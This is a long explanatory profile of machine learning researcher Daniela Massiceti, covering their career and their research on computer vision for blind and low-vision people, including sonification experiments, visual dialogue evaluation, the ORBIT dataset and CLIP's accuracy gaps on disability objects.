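# Daniela Massiceti: career and research on AI for blind and low-vision people

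## Education, posts and the Deep Learning Indaba

Daniela Massiceti is a machine learning researcher from South Africa who specialises in computer vision, or AI that deals with images and video. Their best-known research is on how well AI systems serve people who are blind or have low vision (BLV), which is sight loss that glasses do not correct. It includes ORBIT, a dataset of videos that BLV people took of their own belongings; a study of how well CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, works on BLV people's photographs; and Find My Things, a phone feature that learns to locate a user's possessions. Massiceti did most of this work at Microsoft Research, first in Cambridge, England, and then in Sydney. They left for Canva, an Australian design-software company, in February 2026.

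### From Cape Town to Oxford

Massiceti grew up in South Africa and took a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering at the University of Cape Town and then a master's in neuroscience at Oxford, according to Shasha Network's *Daniela Massiceti*, a podcast episode about careers in technology. The Org's *Daniela Massiceti*, an entry in an online staff directory, lists the first degree as cum laude and the second as with distinction, but neither source gives the years of the degrees.

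Massiceti submitted a doctoral thesis in engineering science from Pembroke College, Oxford, in the summer term of 2019, the first firm date in the record. *Computer vision and natural language processing for people with vision impairment* (Massiceti, 2019) explored ways for a computer to interpret a scene and convey it to a BLV person through sound or conversation. The subject drew on both earlier degrees, and the supervisors came from the same fields, Philip Torr from engineering and Stephen Hicks from neuroscience. The Skye Foundation, which supports South African students abroad, funded the work together with Oxford's Clarendon Fund and engineering department.

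According to his St Catherine's College page, Torr studied pure mathematics at Southampton and took a doctorate in computer vision at Oxford. He then worked for Microsoft Research in Seattle and Cambridge, founded a vision group at Oxford Brookes University and eventually returned to Oxford. In December 2026, the Torr Vision Group there listed four senior researchers, nine research fellows, 21 graduate students and 56 former doctoral students, including Massiceti.

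Much of the group's research is about getting computers to divide camera images into parts and name them. The University of Oxford's *OxSight*, a case study written for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, gives several examples. In semantic segmentation, the software assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as person, table or background. Weakly supervised learning reduces the slow, expensive hand labelling that such software normally needs. In a 2015 system called SemanticPaint, a user walked around a room, touched objects and named them aloud, and the software then predicted labels for the parts the user had not touched. Massiceti was not an author of the SemanticPaint paper, but what they later built at Microsoft is close to this idea of a vision system that learns from whatever its user chooses to show it.

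While still a student, Massiceti pointed out in answers for a University of Oxford profile page, *Showing articles associated with Daniela Massiceti*, that a model depends heavily on its training data. For example, an algorithm for detecting people will fail on a skin colour that was missing from its training images. They thought the hardest problems were building models that could work with small, partly labelled sets of real-world images and apply what the models learned from one task to another.

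### OxSight

Both supervisors were involved in a company where Massiceti also worked. Torr and Hicks began to collaborate in 2015. Hicks had built a prototype visor for studying how people with low vision perceive depth, and Torr's group supplied software that reduces a cluttered scene to the parts that matter for the task. Together they made smart glasses for people who are legally blind but still have some sight, who make up 90% of all legally blind people according to the university. The glasses combine depth cameras, which measure distance, with a see-through display that makes obstacles, faces and objects easier to pick out.

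In 2015 and 2016, a trial with the Royal National Institute of Blind People, a British charity, tested early versions of the glasses with 200 people, under controlled conditions and at home. Two thirds of the participants found them beneficial in a range of environments. Some could recognise faces and expressions a few metres away, according to Oxford University Innovation's *Oxford spinout develops smart glasses giving legally blind the ability to read* (2016). Oxford spun out OxSight in 2016 to turn the research into products, and two models for people with tunnel vision went on sale in 2018. According to the university, they widen a wearer's field of view from between 5 and 10 degrees to 68. By 2020 the company had 43 staff and was testing a third model, for people who have lost central vision. All this information comes from a university promoting its own research, and most of the evidence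 of benefit is what users said about the glasses. It is therefore better evidence that people liked the glasses than of how much the glasses changed what they could do.

The Org lists OxSight among Massiceti's former employers but gives no dates or job title. The company did not exist before 2016, so Massiceti must have worked there during the doctorate or soon after it. OxSight's glasses enhance the image for people with some remaining sight, but they don't help people with none. Massiceti's own research has mostly taken a different approach, turning camera input into sound or words.

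### Microsoft Research and teachable AI

Massiceti then became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. The Org again gives no date, but on a podcast that Microsoft Research published in September 2024, Massiceti traced Find My Things to discussions in "our team" about four years earlier and dated the collection of ORBIT to 2020 and 2021. This suggests they were in Cambridge by about 2020, within a year or so of the thesis.

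The team, called Teachable AI Experiences (Tai X), wants to let people adapt AI systems to themselves, because millions of people do not fit the broad categories that current systems rely on. According to Microsoft Research's *Teachable AI Experiences (Tai X)*, enlarging datasets and adjusting algorithms will never make these systems work for everyone.

Teachable AI is AI that users adapt to themselves by giving it their own examples. Martin Grayson, a software engineer on the team, compares this to adjusting an office chair. If a colleague borrows your desk and changes the height of the chair, you change it back. Grayson thinks people should be able to adjust an AI tool just as easily, by spending a little time showing it what matters to them.

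Few-shot learning makes this practical by training a model to recognise something new from a handful of examples, where a conventional object detector may need hundreds or thousands of images. For example, you might want your phone to tell your sunglasses from your partner's. No public dataset contains either pair, and taking a thousand photographs of them would be impractical, but a few short videos of each may be enough for a model that has already learned about objects in general.

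Massiceti's later work also involves multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, in this case images and text. A user could show such a model a photograph of two tins and ask which one holds the tomatoes. The model needs no training from the user because it has already learned to connect pictures with words from a very large collection of both, but BLV people contribute few of those pictures. In their Microsoft Research profile, Massiceti describes their interest as making AI work for people in the "tails" of the user distribution, meaning those who differ most from the typical user.

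Before working on object recognition, the Tai X team had been developing PeopleLens, a head-worn camera for BLV children that described who was around them, where those people were and whether they were looking at the wearer. The team soon realised that each person wanted something different described. Social situations are complicated, which makes it difficult to personalise a system for them, so the researchers looked for about the simplest AI technology on which they could study personalisation. They chose object recognisers, which many BLV people already used and which could identify a chair or a table but not a particular set of house keys.

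Massiceti brought machine learning to a group whose leaders come from the study of how people use technology. Cecily Morrison, who co-leads Tai X, works in human-computer interaction. She recounts in Microsoft's *Cecily Morrison* that she started out in mathematics and economics, switched to anthropology, did research in Hungary and taught children about technology before taking a doctorate in computer science. Her earlier projects at the Cambridge laboratory include Code Jumper, which lets children with visual disabilities write programs by handling physical objects, and Assess MS, which uses a depth-sensing camera to help doctors follow the progress of multiple sclerosis. More recently she has turned to how researchers measure AI. She argues in Forward Future's *A Day in the Life of a Researcher at Microsoft* that researchers are unlikely to reach their goals unless they define them through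 their evaluations, and she wants disabled people and other communities to have a say in those evaluations.

The other co-lead is Anja Thieme. According to her Microsoft Research profile, the team wants people outside the laboratory to help design and evaluate AI systems and to influence the underlying data and models. Grayson builds the team's many prototypes. He told the podcast that he was proud of the "graveyard" of discarded versions behind Find My Things. Camilla Longden worked with Massiceti on that project and on the CLIP study. Edward Cutrell, an accessibility specialist, co-wrote the ORBIT and Find My Things papers. Katja Hofmann, who co-wrote the ORBIT paper, is an expert in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

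### Sydney and Canva

In August 2022 Massiceti moved to Sydney and stayed with Microsoft, though the company's published version of Massiceti's June 2024 talk, *Insights into the Challenges and Opportunities of Large Multi-Modal Models* (Massiceti, 2024), still places them at the Cambridge laboratory. From Australia they continued to work with the Tai X group, and in April 2024 Microsoft added Find My Things to Seeing AI, its free app that describes a user's surroundings aloud.

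In 2023 and 2024, Massiceti co-organised the VizWiz Grand Challenge workshop at CVPR, the main computer vision conference. The annual workshop is built around photographs taken by blind people. In 2025 they served as an area chair, overseeing the review of papers, for the datasets and benchmarks track of the machine learning conference NeurIPS. In these years they also published work unrelated to disability, including a benchmark of unusually difficult few-shot tasks and a study of how multimodal models store and transfer information.

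The sources disagree about Massiceti's rank at the end of the Microsoft years. Microsoft's profile had them as a senior researcher in November 2025, while The Org had them as a principal researcher in March 2026. A late promotion would explain the difference. By March, though, the directory was out of date about the employer, because Massiceti, in *Recent News*, reports joining Canva in February 2026 as a staff research scientist and research lead. (The Org also credits them with research behind a PowerPoint feature, three patents and a win in Microsoft's global hackathon. Those claims rest on the directory, whereas Microsoft itself documents the Seeing AI feature.)

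Canva makes online software for graphic design. Its main campus is in Sydney, and its research group is part of its generative AI division, according to its job advertisement *Senior Research Scientist* (2026). Massiceti's announcement gives the title of the new post but not its subject. The month before, CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, had accepted two more of Massiceti's papers on disability, one about AI-generated images and one about collecting an Indian counterpart to the ORBIT dataset.

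### The Deep Learning Indaba

While still a doctoral student, Massiceti joined the organisers of the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual week of teaching and debate that aims to strengthen machine learning in Africa. "Indaba" is a Zulu word for a gathering.

The founders of the Deep Learning Indaba used a count of conference papers to show why Africa needed it. In *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, Mohamed (2017) found that none of the papers accepted in 2016 by NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS, had an author at an African research institution. He also found none when he extended the search to ten years. In 2016, more than 1,000 of the authors worked at American institutions and more than 150 at British ones. Mohamed acknowledges that the count covers a single conference, ignores rejected papers and leaves out Africans who work on other continents. It would not have counted a South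 African at Oxford, such as Massiceti, as African. He also saw reason for optimism in the same data, because Indian institutions had no accepted papers in 2006 but about 20 authors a year by 2017.

The first Indaba met at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg from 10 to 15 September 2017, with almost 300 participants from 22 African countries. Its eight organisers did not include Massiceti. *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019) lists Massiceti among the 13 volunteer organisers of the second meeting, held at Stellenbosch the following year. The list gives affiliations but not duties, so Massiceti's share of the work is unclear. Applications had risen from about 750 to 1,298, of which the organisers accepted 571. At least two reviewers read each application without seeing the applicant's name, country or institution. The organisers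 then balanced the scores against other aims, including funding at least two people from every African country. Travel and student support took 44% of the budget. Women made up 28% of participants, up from under a quarter, and the organisers set a target of 35% for later years.

By then the Indaba had also started IndabaX, a programme of local events in 13 countries, and two awards for African research. Its effect on research is hard to judge. Mohamed and colleagues point to two papers at NeurIPS 2018, by groups at Stellenbosch and the Witwatersrand, which they believe were the first in the main programme to come entirely from African institutions. But submissions were due in May, four months before the second Indaba, in Stellenbosch, so that meeting cannot have produced the papers, although the first may have helped. The Indaba's influence on other schools is clearer, since the founders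 of similar ones in Romania, Indonesia and Uruguay all said that it had inspired them.

Microsoft sponsored the Stellenbosch meeting and announced Hofmann as a speaker on reinforcement learning (Microsoft Research, *Deep Learning Indaba 2018*, 2018). So she and Massiceti both had a part in the event before they became colleagues, though no published account links this to Massiceti's later job.

In 2019 the Indaba moved to Nairobi, where the organisers hoped to host 700 people. The Deep Learning Indaba listed Massiceti, still a doctoral candidate, as a speaker on computer vision and presentation skills. Saumya Jetley, a labmate from Torr's group, was also there to teach computer vision. Despite early worries about money, the meeting was still an annual event in 2023, according to Saarland University's *Deborah Kanubala is co organizing Deep Learning Indaba* (2023). Massiceti's Microsoft profile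 still called them an organiser in November 2025, but their last dated role is the teaching in Nairobi.

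## Doctoral research on sound, scenes and visual dialogue

Massiceti's doctoral thesis, written under Torr and Hicks, starts from the limits of the usual aids for blind and low-vision people. A white cane detects only what it touches, and navigation apps guide people between stored landmarks, so neither can warn of a moving bus, a red traffic light or an open manhole. In 2019, few devices interpreted a scene as it changed. Massiceti thought that advances in machine learning and the spread of smartphones had made such devices possible.

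The thesis aims to make a computer understand a scene, to relay the scene to the user, and to evaluate the models that relay it in words.

### Learning to segment from image labels

The first aim led to *Bottom-Up Top-Down Cues for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Hou, Dokania and colleagues, 2016), which Massiceti wrote with five co-authors. It presents a method for semantic segmentation that uses image labels, which list the objects in a photograph but not their positions, instead of hand-drawn outlines.

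The method begins with two rough maps of each simple photograph. A saliency map marks whatever stands out from the background, and an attention map marks the areas that most affect an image classifier's score for a particular label, such as "dog". Together they give a fair first guess at which pixels show the dog. The software then estimates the class of every pixel with the current model, adjusts the model to fit those estimates, and repeats both steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation. A bad estimate can make the next adjustment worse, so the first guess matters a lot. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of photographs, the method performed much better than other systems that learned from weak labels.

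Massiceti thought image labels would be easy to collect from blind and low-vision users as they handled objects in daily life. Someone holding a mug can name it, even if they cannot trace its outline on a screen. But the experiments used an existing dataset, so they did not test whether users would supply the labels or whether the labels would be good enough.

### Turning a scene into sound

One of the thesis's two ways of relaying a scene is to turn images into sound. This is a form of sensory substitution, which presents information from one sense through another. A well-known example is The vOICe, which sweeps across a camera image from left to right. Pitch represents height in the image and loudness represents brightness, as *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image to sound* explains. The resulting sound describes a flat picture, but someone walking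 needs to know how far away things are. In *Stereosonic vision*, Massiceti, Hicks and van Rheede (2018) therefore designed two methods that start from a three-dimensional model of the surroundings.

The first method simulates echolocation, which some blind people use to judge their surroundings from the echoes of their tongue clicks. Every 1.75 seconds, the user hears a click and the computer sends out 900 virtual particles in a 30-by-30 grid, covering 90 degrees both horizontally and vertically in front of the user's head. A particle makes a pop only if it hits something within three metres. The pop's delay and volume indicate distance, and its balance between the two ears indicates direction. The pattern of pops gives some idea of an object's shape. The researchers made these echoes slower than real ones so that people could interpret them more easily.

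In the second method, each obstacle hums at its own pitch and the walls share a deep hum. A hum starts when the user comes within a set distance, three metres for an obstacle, and grows steadily louder as the user gets closer. It conveys distance and direction but not shape.

Eighteen sighted volunteers in Oxford tried both methods in virtual reality. Each wore headphones and a headset containing a tablet that tracked their movements, and walked through the virtual spaces in a large hall or on a lawn. One space was a maze of right-angled turns with a single route to the goal. The other was a corridor six metres wide with five columns placed at random. The goal made a pinging sound. Participants first navigated both spaces by sight, then with cardboard over the screen, six times with each method.

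| Average result | Sight | Echolocation | Humming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze: time to goal | 16 s | 74 s | 61 s |
| Maze: walking speed | 0.96 m/s | 0.34 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| Maze: collisions in six trials | 0.06 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Corridor: time to goal | 13 s | 102 s | 85 s |
| Corridor: walking speed | 0.98 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Corridor: collisions in six trials | 0.17 | 8.3 | 15.5 |

After very little training, people could find their way by sound alone, but slowly. Massiceti and colleagues report that they were 65% slower than with sight, which matches the drop in walking speed. They also took longer routes, so they needed about four times as long as with sight to complete the maze and seven times as long for the corridor. These averages exclude 11 trials in which someone did not reach the goal within 150 seconds, so they slightly understate the difficulty.

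Participants walked faster with humming in both spaces, although the difference in corridor times could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Humming times also improved with practice. Between the first and sixth trials, the average fell from 76 to 48 seconds in the maze and from 94 to 66 seconds in the corridor. Echolocation times did not improve significantly.

Even so, people preferred echolocation in the corridor. Of the 14 who answered a survey, 79% thought it manageable with training, compared with 36% for humming. The researchers suggest that participants may have been anticipating how much they could improve at it. A simpler explanation is that they hit things almost twice as often with humming, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). They also reported that overlapping hums made it hard to find the gaps between obstacles.

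These tests left out much of what makes a real street dangerous. The computer had the position of every wall and column, whereas a real device would have to work out these positions almost instantly from cameras and depth sensors. Nothing in the virtual spaces moved, and a collision caused only a gentle vibration. The headphones also blocked outside noise, which BLV people rely on to stay oriented. Neither method, as tested, could convey the colour of a traffic light.

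It is also unclear how well the results apply to BLV people, since all the participants could see. People who lost their sight early often locate sounds better than sighted people do, and many already use echoes to detect obstacles. But people blind from birth may represent large spaces differently, which could cancel out this advantage. The researchers thought it "too bold" to claim that their methods were detailed enough for seamless navigation.

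### Visual dialogue and FlipDial

The other way of relaying a scene was visual dialogue, in which a system answers a user's series of questions about one image. Later questions can depend on earlier ones, so a user who has learned that there is a dog might ask what colour it is. A team led by Abhishek Das introduced the task in *Visual Dialog* (2016), and the first use they suggested was helping visually impaired people understand their surroundings and social media. Their dataset, VisDial, contains about 120,000 training photographs, each with a caption and ten questions and answers written by pairs of online workers.

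In *FlipDial* (2018), Massiceti, Siddharth and colleagues wanted a system that could ask questions as well as answer them. For example, if a visually impaired user asks where the tea is, the system may need to ask whether they want Earl Grey or rooibos. The researchers called this two-way visual dialogue. In one-way visual dialogue, the system only answers.

FlipDial treats a conversation as an image. It turns each word into a list of numbers and stacks the lists into a grid, one grid per sentence. Ten questions and ten answers form an image with 20 layers, much as a colour photograph has layers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the standard tool for images at the time, can process all the layers together. FlipDial also learns a range of plausible answers and picks from it at random, so it can answer the same question in several ways. This makes its answers more varied but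 can also make them less reliable. In one published example, it generated six answers to whether a man was wearing a hat, three yes and three no.

Das's team had proposed a way to score such systems. Each question comes with 100 candidate answers, including the one the human gave. The system ranks them, and its mean rank is the average position of the human's answer, so lower is better. When the candidates were ranked by the probability each model assigned them, FlipDial did worse than the best model from Das's team, at 20.4 against 17.1. Massiceti and colleagues then ranked the candidates by their similarity to the answer each model produced, and FlipDial did better, at 25.7 against 31.3. Their claim to the best result therefore depended on the new scoring method. They had a good reason for the change, since a user hears the answer a system produces and not its ranking of the candidates.

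### A method that ignores the image

Later in 2018, Massiceti and three Oxford colleagues questioned the whole basis of these scores. Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from 1936, to rank VisDial's candidate answers without looking at the image or the earlier conversation. It works in three steps:

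1. Convert every word into 300 numbers with an existing language tool, and average them to get one list of numbers for each question (q) and each answer (a).
2. Use the training examples to find two matrices, W_Q and W_A, that make the transformed questions W_Qᵀq and the transformed answers W_Aᵀa correlate as strongly as possible. This has an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training.
3. Transform a new question and its 100 candidate answers in the same way, and rank the candidates by how closely they match the question.

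In effect, the method learns what kind of answer usually follows what kind of question, such as a number after "how many". It took two seconds to train, compared with more than two days for FlipDial, and had about a hundredth as many adjustable values. Its mean rank was 16.2, better than the 16.8 of a neural network that used both the image and the conversation, but worse than the best model's 14.2. Adding images during training worsened its mean rank to 18.3.

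This suggested that systems could do well on VisDial by exploiting patterns in the questions and answers. The researchers also tried absurd questions on online demonstrations of existing models, including Massiceti's own earlier model, FlipDial. Shown a photograph of a man and a woman sitting in front of a mural, a model answered "About 2 years old" when asked how old the baby was and "Three" when asked how many cows there were.

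Das, Parikh and Batra, creators of VisDial, objected in *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* (2019) that the simple method did well only on mean rank. It ranked the human's answer first only 17% of the time, compared with about 42% for their neural networks. They also noted that they had already reported strong results for models that saw only the question.

They were right that the simple method was far from the best overall, but their own figures support the worry about the dataset. One of their neural networks ranked the human's answer first 39.8% of the time when given only the question, and 41.8% of the time when also given the image and the conversation.

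In a rebuttal added to the paper, Massiceti and colleagues said that they were not recommending the method and that a poor score did not prove its answers were bad. For example, when the question was whether a woman had long hair, the method ranked the human's answer, "No", 41st, behind "No, it is short hair" and "Short". This is a fair criticism of the ranking, but it doesn't show that the method could answer the question, because it had no access to the image and couldn't detect that her hair was short.

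### Scoring the answers themselves

The thesis proposed a different evaluation, which *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) developed further. The system writes its own answer, and software compares it with a set of acceptable answers instead of one. Some measures count shared words and phrases, while others compare meaning, so "short" can get credit when the human wrote "not long".

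The acceptable answers were hard to identify because VisDial's creators had asked people to judge all 100 candidates for fewer than 1% of the questions. The researchers estimated that judging the rest would cost over $500,000, so they instead trained the correlation method on the existing judgements and used it to select the candidates most similar to the human's answer.

The resulting answer sets were usable but imperfect. On average, 62% of the answers the method selected were also in the human-approved sets, but it found only 33% of the approved answers. When online workers checked the sets, they kept 71% of the automatic selections and 81% of the human ones. The human judgements were also imperfect, as judges had rejected the original person's answer for about a fifth of the validation questions they judged.

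The new evaluation changed which neural network performed best. RVA had led the others on every ranking measure, but an older model, HCIAE, beat it on all but one of the new measures. The correlation method, which still ignored the image, came last on almost all of them, and this counts in favour of the new scoring. But the questions were the same, so a system could still get credit for a good guess.

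Das and colleagues thought the best evaluation would have people use a system to achieve something, such as understanding their surroundings, though this would be expensive. The Oxford group had similarly suggested judging a dialogue by whether it helps with a further task. None of these papers tried such a test with BLV people. The models are now mainly of historical interest, since general-purpose multimodal models can answer questions about photographs without training on VisDial.

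### What the data leave out

The absurd answers about babies and cows fit the view Massiceti had expressed as a student in the University of Oxford profile, that models fail on whatever their training data leave out. Besides skin colour, Massiceti gave the example of a system trained only on people with visible faces, which could not be expected to recognise someone whose face is hidden. VisDial had a similar gap. Its questions were about the accompanying images, so training on it did little to teach models to reply that there was no baby.

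At the end of the thesis, Massiceti warned that images from real BLV users could be expected to differ considerably from those in standard datasets, which the thesis's own models had learned from. Models would also have to run within the limits of mobile devices. ORBIT later addressed the first problem with videos by BLV people.

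## Benchmark tests on images taken by blind and low-vision people

At Microsoft, Massiceti set out to measure how much the difference between images taken by blind and low-vision people and standard images affects how well AI models perform, first with ORBIT and then with the study of CLIP.

### Filming ORBIT

The ORBIT dataset is meant to help researchers build teachable object recognisers, which learn to recognise a user's belongings from a few videos or photos the user takes. Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) argued in *ORBIT* that the pictures in standard few-shot learning datasets were too clean, with even lighting and similar camera angles. A blind person may leave half of an object out of the frame, cover it with a hand or film it in a dark room. Two earlier datasets did include photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, but one covered only 19 objects and had two photographers,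 one of them sighted. The other, VizWiz, had about 31,000 photographs from 11,000 people but no labels for the objects in them.

The researchers therefore asked BLV people to choose, film and name their own things. The researchers chose video because a blind person taking a single photograph may miss the object. A video is more likely to catch it and takes less work than retaking a photograph several times. In *Disability-first Dataset Creation* (2021), Theodorou, Massiceti and colleagues describe how they revised the procedure over several rounds of collection.

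The filming instructions relied on touch. Collectors put one hand next to the object, held the phone close to it and slowly drew the phone back to their body at shoulder height. Then they turned the object and filmed another side. The app ticked every five seconds to help with timing. They made "clean" videos of each object alone on a clear surface and "clutter" videos of it among other things. The team started in the UK, then invited people from around the world and asked them for fewer, shorter videos.

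Ninety-seven people sent in 4,733 videos. The researchers removed unsuitable ones, leaving a benchmark of 3,822 videos of 486 objects, recorded by 77 people. Remote controls, keys, wallets and guide canes were among the most common objects, but more than half of the categories contained just one object. The contributors came from high-income countries, so the benchmark provides little information about homes and belongings elsewhere.

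### Teaching a recogniser

A teachable recogniser works in three steps:

1. **Train.** Developers train a model on many people's objects, with only a few examples of each, so that it gets good at learning new ones.
2. **Personalise.** A new user films a few of their own objects, and the model adapts to them.
3. **Recognise.** The user points the phone at a scene, and the model labels each frame of the video.

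The researchers split the benchmark by person to measure how well a model adapts to someone new. Twelve collectors had filmed only one object each, so the team merged their videos with one another's or with those of people who had filmed two. This left 67 "users": 44 for training, 6 for tuning and 17 for testing. Models do not train on the test users' videos.

Suppose a test user films five objects: keys, a wallet, sunglasses, a guide cane and a remote control. A prototype network, one of the four methods the researchers tried, turns each short clip into a list of numbers called features. It averages the features of each object's clips to get a prototype for that object, then gives a new frame the label of the nearest prototype. Real lists are long, but the arithmetic is the same with two numbers. If two clips of the keys have features (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.4), the keys' prototype is (0.8,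 0.3). A new frame at (0.7, 0.2) is 0.14 from that prototype. If the wallet's prototype is (0.2, 0.6), the frame is 0.64 from it, so the network labels the frame as keys.

Averaging also takes little computation. Personalising a prototype network took about a hundredth as much as fine-tuning, the most demanding method, which makes averaging more practical on a phone.

The main measure is frame accuracy, the percentage of frames in a video that are labeled correctly. The last column of the table shows the results when Massiceti and colleagues trained the same methods on Meta-Dataset, a standard collection of images, instead of ORBIT.

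| How the method adapts to a user | ORBIT training, clean videos | ORBIT training, clutter videos | Meta-Dataset training, clean videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype network: averages the examples | 65% | 50% | 59% |
| CNAPs: generates a classifier from the examples | 66% | 51% | 52% |
| MAML: takes 15 training steps | 71% | 52% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning: takes 50 training steps | 69% | 54% | 61% |

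The clutter videos are the more realistic test, because people usually need help finding an object among others. The best possible score on them was about 95%, because the object was out of frame about 5% of the time. All four methods averaged far below that, and their accuracy varied widely between users. For some test users, the prototype network's accuracy was as low as 25%, compared with 20% for random guessing among five objects.

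Training on Meta-Dataset gave worse results with every method, which suggests it was worth collecting data from BLV people. But Meta-Dataset contains still images, so some of the difference may come from using video rather than from who recorded it.

Hardware limits at the time also affected the scores. To save memory, the researchers shrank each frame from 1,080 pixels square to 84, which destroyed most small details. They planned to use larger images later. One test user had also supplied about ten times as many clutter videos per object as the average, which probably skewed the clutter results towards that person.

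### Testing CLIP

Developers can also start from a model already trained on a huge number of web images, such as OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has two networks, one that turns images into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text. During training, CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar numbers.

CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means choosing the right label for an image without having been given example images for the candidate labels. It converts the image and each label into numbers and picks the label whose numbers are most similar to the image's. Developers often build CLIP into other systems without changing it, so those systems can have the same weaknesses.

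In *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023), Massiceti, Longden and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP, each trained on 80 million to 3.8 billion pairs of images and captions. They compared the models' accuracy on ORBIT and 8,900 labelled photographs from VizWiz with their accuracy on two standard collections of web images. On average, CLIP was 15 percentage points less accurate on the images taken by blind and low-vision people. The gap was 6.7 points for the best version and 22.8 for the worst.

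Each test offered the same number of labels, but the objects differed between datasets, so some of this gap may come from harder labels. The researchers' more detailed tests avoid much of this problem by comparing results within the BLV data.

**Objects.** In these studies, a disability object is one that assists BLV people, such as a guide cane or a Braille display. The researchers gave CLIP frames from ORBIT and 20 labels to choose from. On clean videos, CLIP was right 58.9% of the time for non-disability objects, 41.8% for disability objects and 36.5% for objects that only BLV people use. On clutter videos, the figures were 50.9%, 25.8% and 22.6%. The paper's text gives gaps of 21.1 and 25.3 points for clean videos, but these match the average gaps across clean and clutter videos in its table. Braille note-takers, talking book devices and liquid level indicators, which warn that a cup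 is nearly full, were among the objects CLIP identified least accurately.

The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each image-quality fault affected CLIP's accuracy, holding the other faults constant. In ORBIT, bad lighting reduced accuracy by 23 points, blur by 11, and an unusual viewpoint or a partly hidden object by 9 each. In VizWiz, a partly hidden object reduced it by 14 points and blur by only 1. Bad framing was associated with higher accuracy in ORBIT because the filming instructions had collectors start close to the object, so the frames that cut it off also showed it large. Most faults did no more harm to accuracy on disability objects than on other objects, so image quality doesn't explain why CLIP did worse on disability objects.

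Blind and low-vision people often describe objects by how they feel to the touch. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate when a label included an object's colour, as in "yellow mug", than when it included the material, as in "plastic cup". This may be partly because colour narrows the choice more, since many household objects are plastic and few are yellow. But adding the material to an object's name also made the label match the object's image slightly less well, which the number of plastic objects can't explain.

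### Would more web data help?

To find out why CLIP did badly on disability objects, Massiceti and colleagues searched the captions of three large training sets. In LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion captions, they found 70,939 mentions of 222 terms for disability objects, or about 320 per term. They found 1,550,043 mentions of 312 terms for other objects, or about 4,970 per term, nearly 16 times as many. They report ratios of 16 to 17 across the three sets.

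This ratio depends heavily on the method of counting. The researchers started with two search terms for each kind of object but expanded this to 15 for disability objects. Many of the extra terms are probably rare, which lowers the average. Counting mentions per kind of object would give a much smaller gap, perhaps two- or threefold, though that would favour disability objects because they had more terms. Disability objects are clearly rarer in the captions, but the 16-fold difference applies only to the average search term. The search covered only captions, so it missed any guide canes that were pictured but not mentioned.

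CLIP's accuracy generally rose with the size of its training set, but the gap between disability objects and other objects stayed about the same. The researchers concluded that collecting more web data may not be enough to close the gap. Their evidence supports this for more data of the same kind. LAION-2B has seven times as many noun phrases as LAION-400M but less than four times as many distinct ones, so much of the extra material is repetition. Deliberately including websites of assistive-device makers, as the researchers suggest, might have a different effect.

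Five example images of each object helped much more. The researchers used the same prototype method as in ORBIT, with features from CLIP.

| Average accuracy of 25 CLIP versions | Clean, no examples | Clean, five examples | Clutter, no examples | Clutter, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability objects | 41.8% | 86.2% | 25.8% | 54.5% |
| Other objects | 58.9% | 88.3% | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 17.1 | 2.1 | 25.1 | 14.6 |

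The examples almost eliminated the gap on clean videos. On clutter videos, they doubled accuracy on disability objects, but a large gap remained even with 40 examples. More web data in the original training set also helped, provided that someone supplied a few pictures of the object. With those examples, the gap was nine to ten times larger for versions trained on fewer than 100 million pairs than for those trained on at least a billion.

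These results also show why the researchers call the zero-shot test a worst case, since it measures CLIP without adaptation and a developer who adapts the model can do much better. But many developers do not adapt it, and the researchers found similar problems in other models that use CLIP. DALL-E 2, an image generator, produced the right object in 74 of 80 pictures of ordinary objects but only 18 of 80 pictures of disability objects. When the prompt was "guide cane", it tended to produce a walking stick. The test was small, covering 20 objects that the researchers had picked because CLIP did especially well or badly on them.

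In the June 2024 talk about the study, Massiceti called for more research on how models learn about rare things and for more disability content in training data. Massiceti said the team was working with disabled communities on fair ways to collect this content. Massiceti also co-wrote a study of how multimodal models store information and a 2024 paper on using knowledge from image generators to improve CLIP's reasoning about pictures and words.

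### Newer models

Newer multimodal models can be very accurate on good photographs by BLV people, but they still do worse on flawed ones and, at least in 2025, on disability objects. None of the studies below repeats the comparison with web images, so they can't show how much of CLIP's 15-point gap remains. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

The closest follow-up, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), tested how well seven openly available models could name the objects in 1,036 clips from ORBIT itself. Accuracy was 52% to 70% for general objects and 21% to 44% for assistive ones, and every model scored at least 20 percentage points lower on assistive objects. The figures aren't directly comparable with CLIP's, because these models had no list of labels to choose from and another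 language model graded their answers. But assistive objects were difficult for these models too, even though their design is very different from CLIP's.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked the models about things that were not in the videos. The best model handled only 18% of these questions correctly, and the models usually invented an answer. Massiceti had found the same fault in visual dialogue models in 2018.

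Image quality also remains a problem. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025), Garg, Morgan and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

| Model | No flaws | At least one flaw | Several flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
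| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

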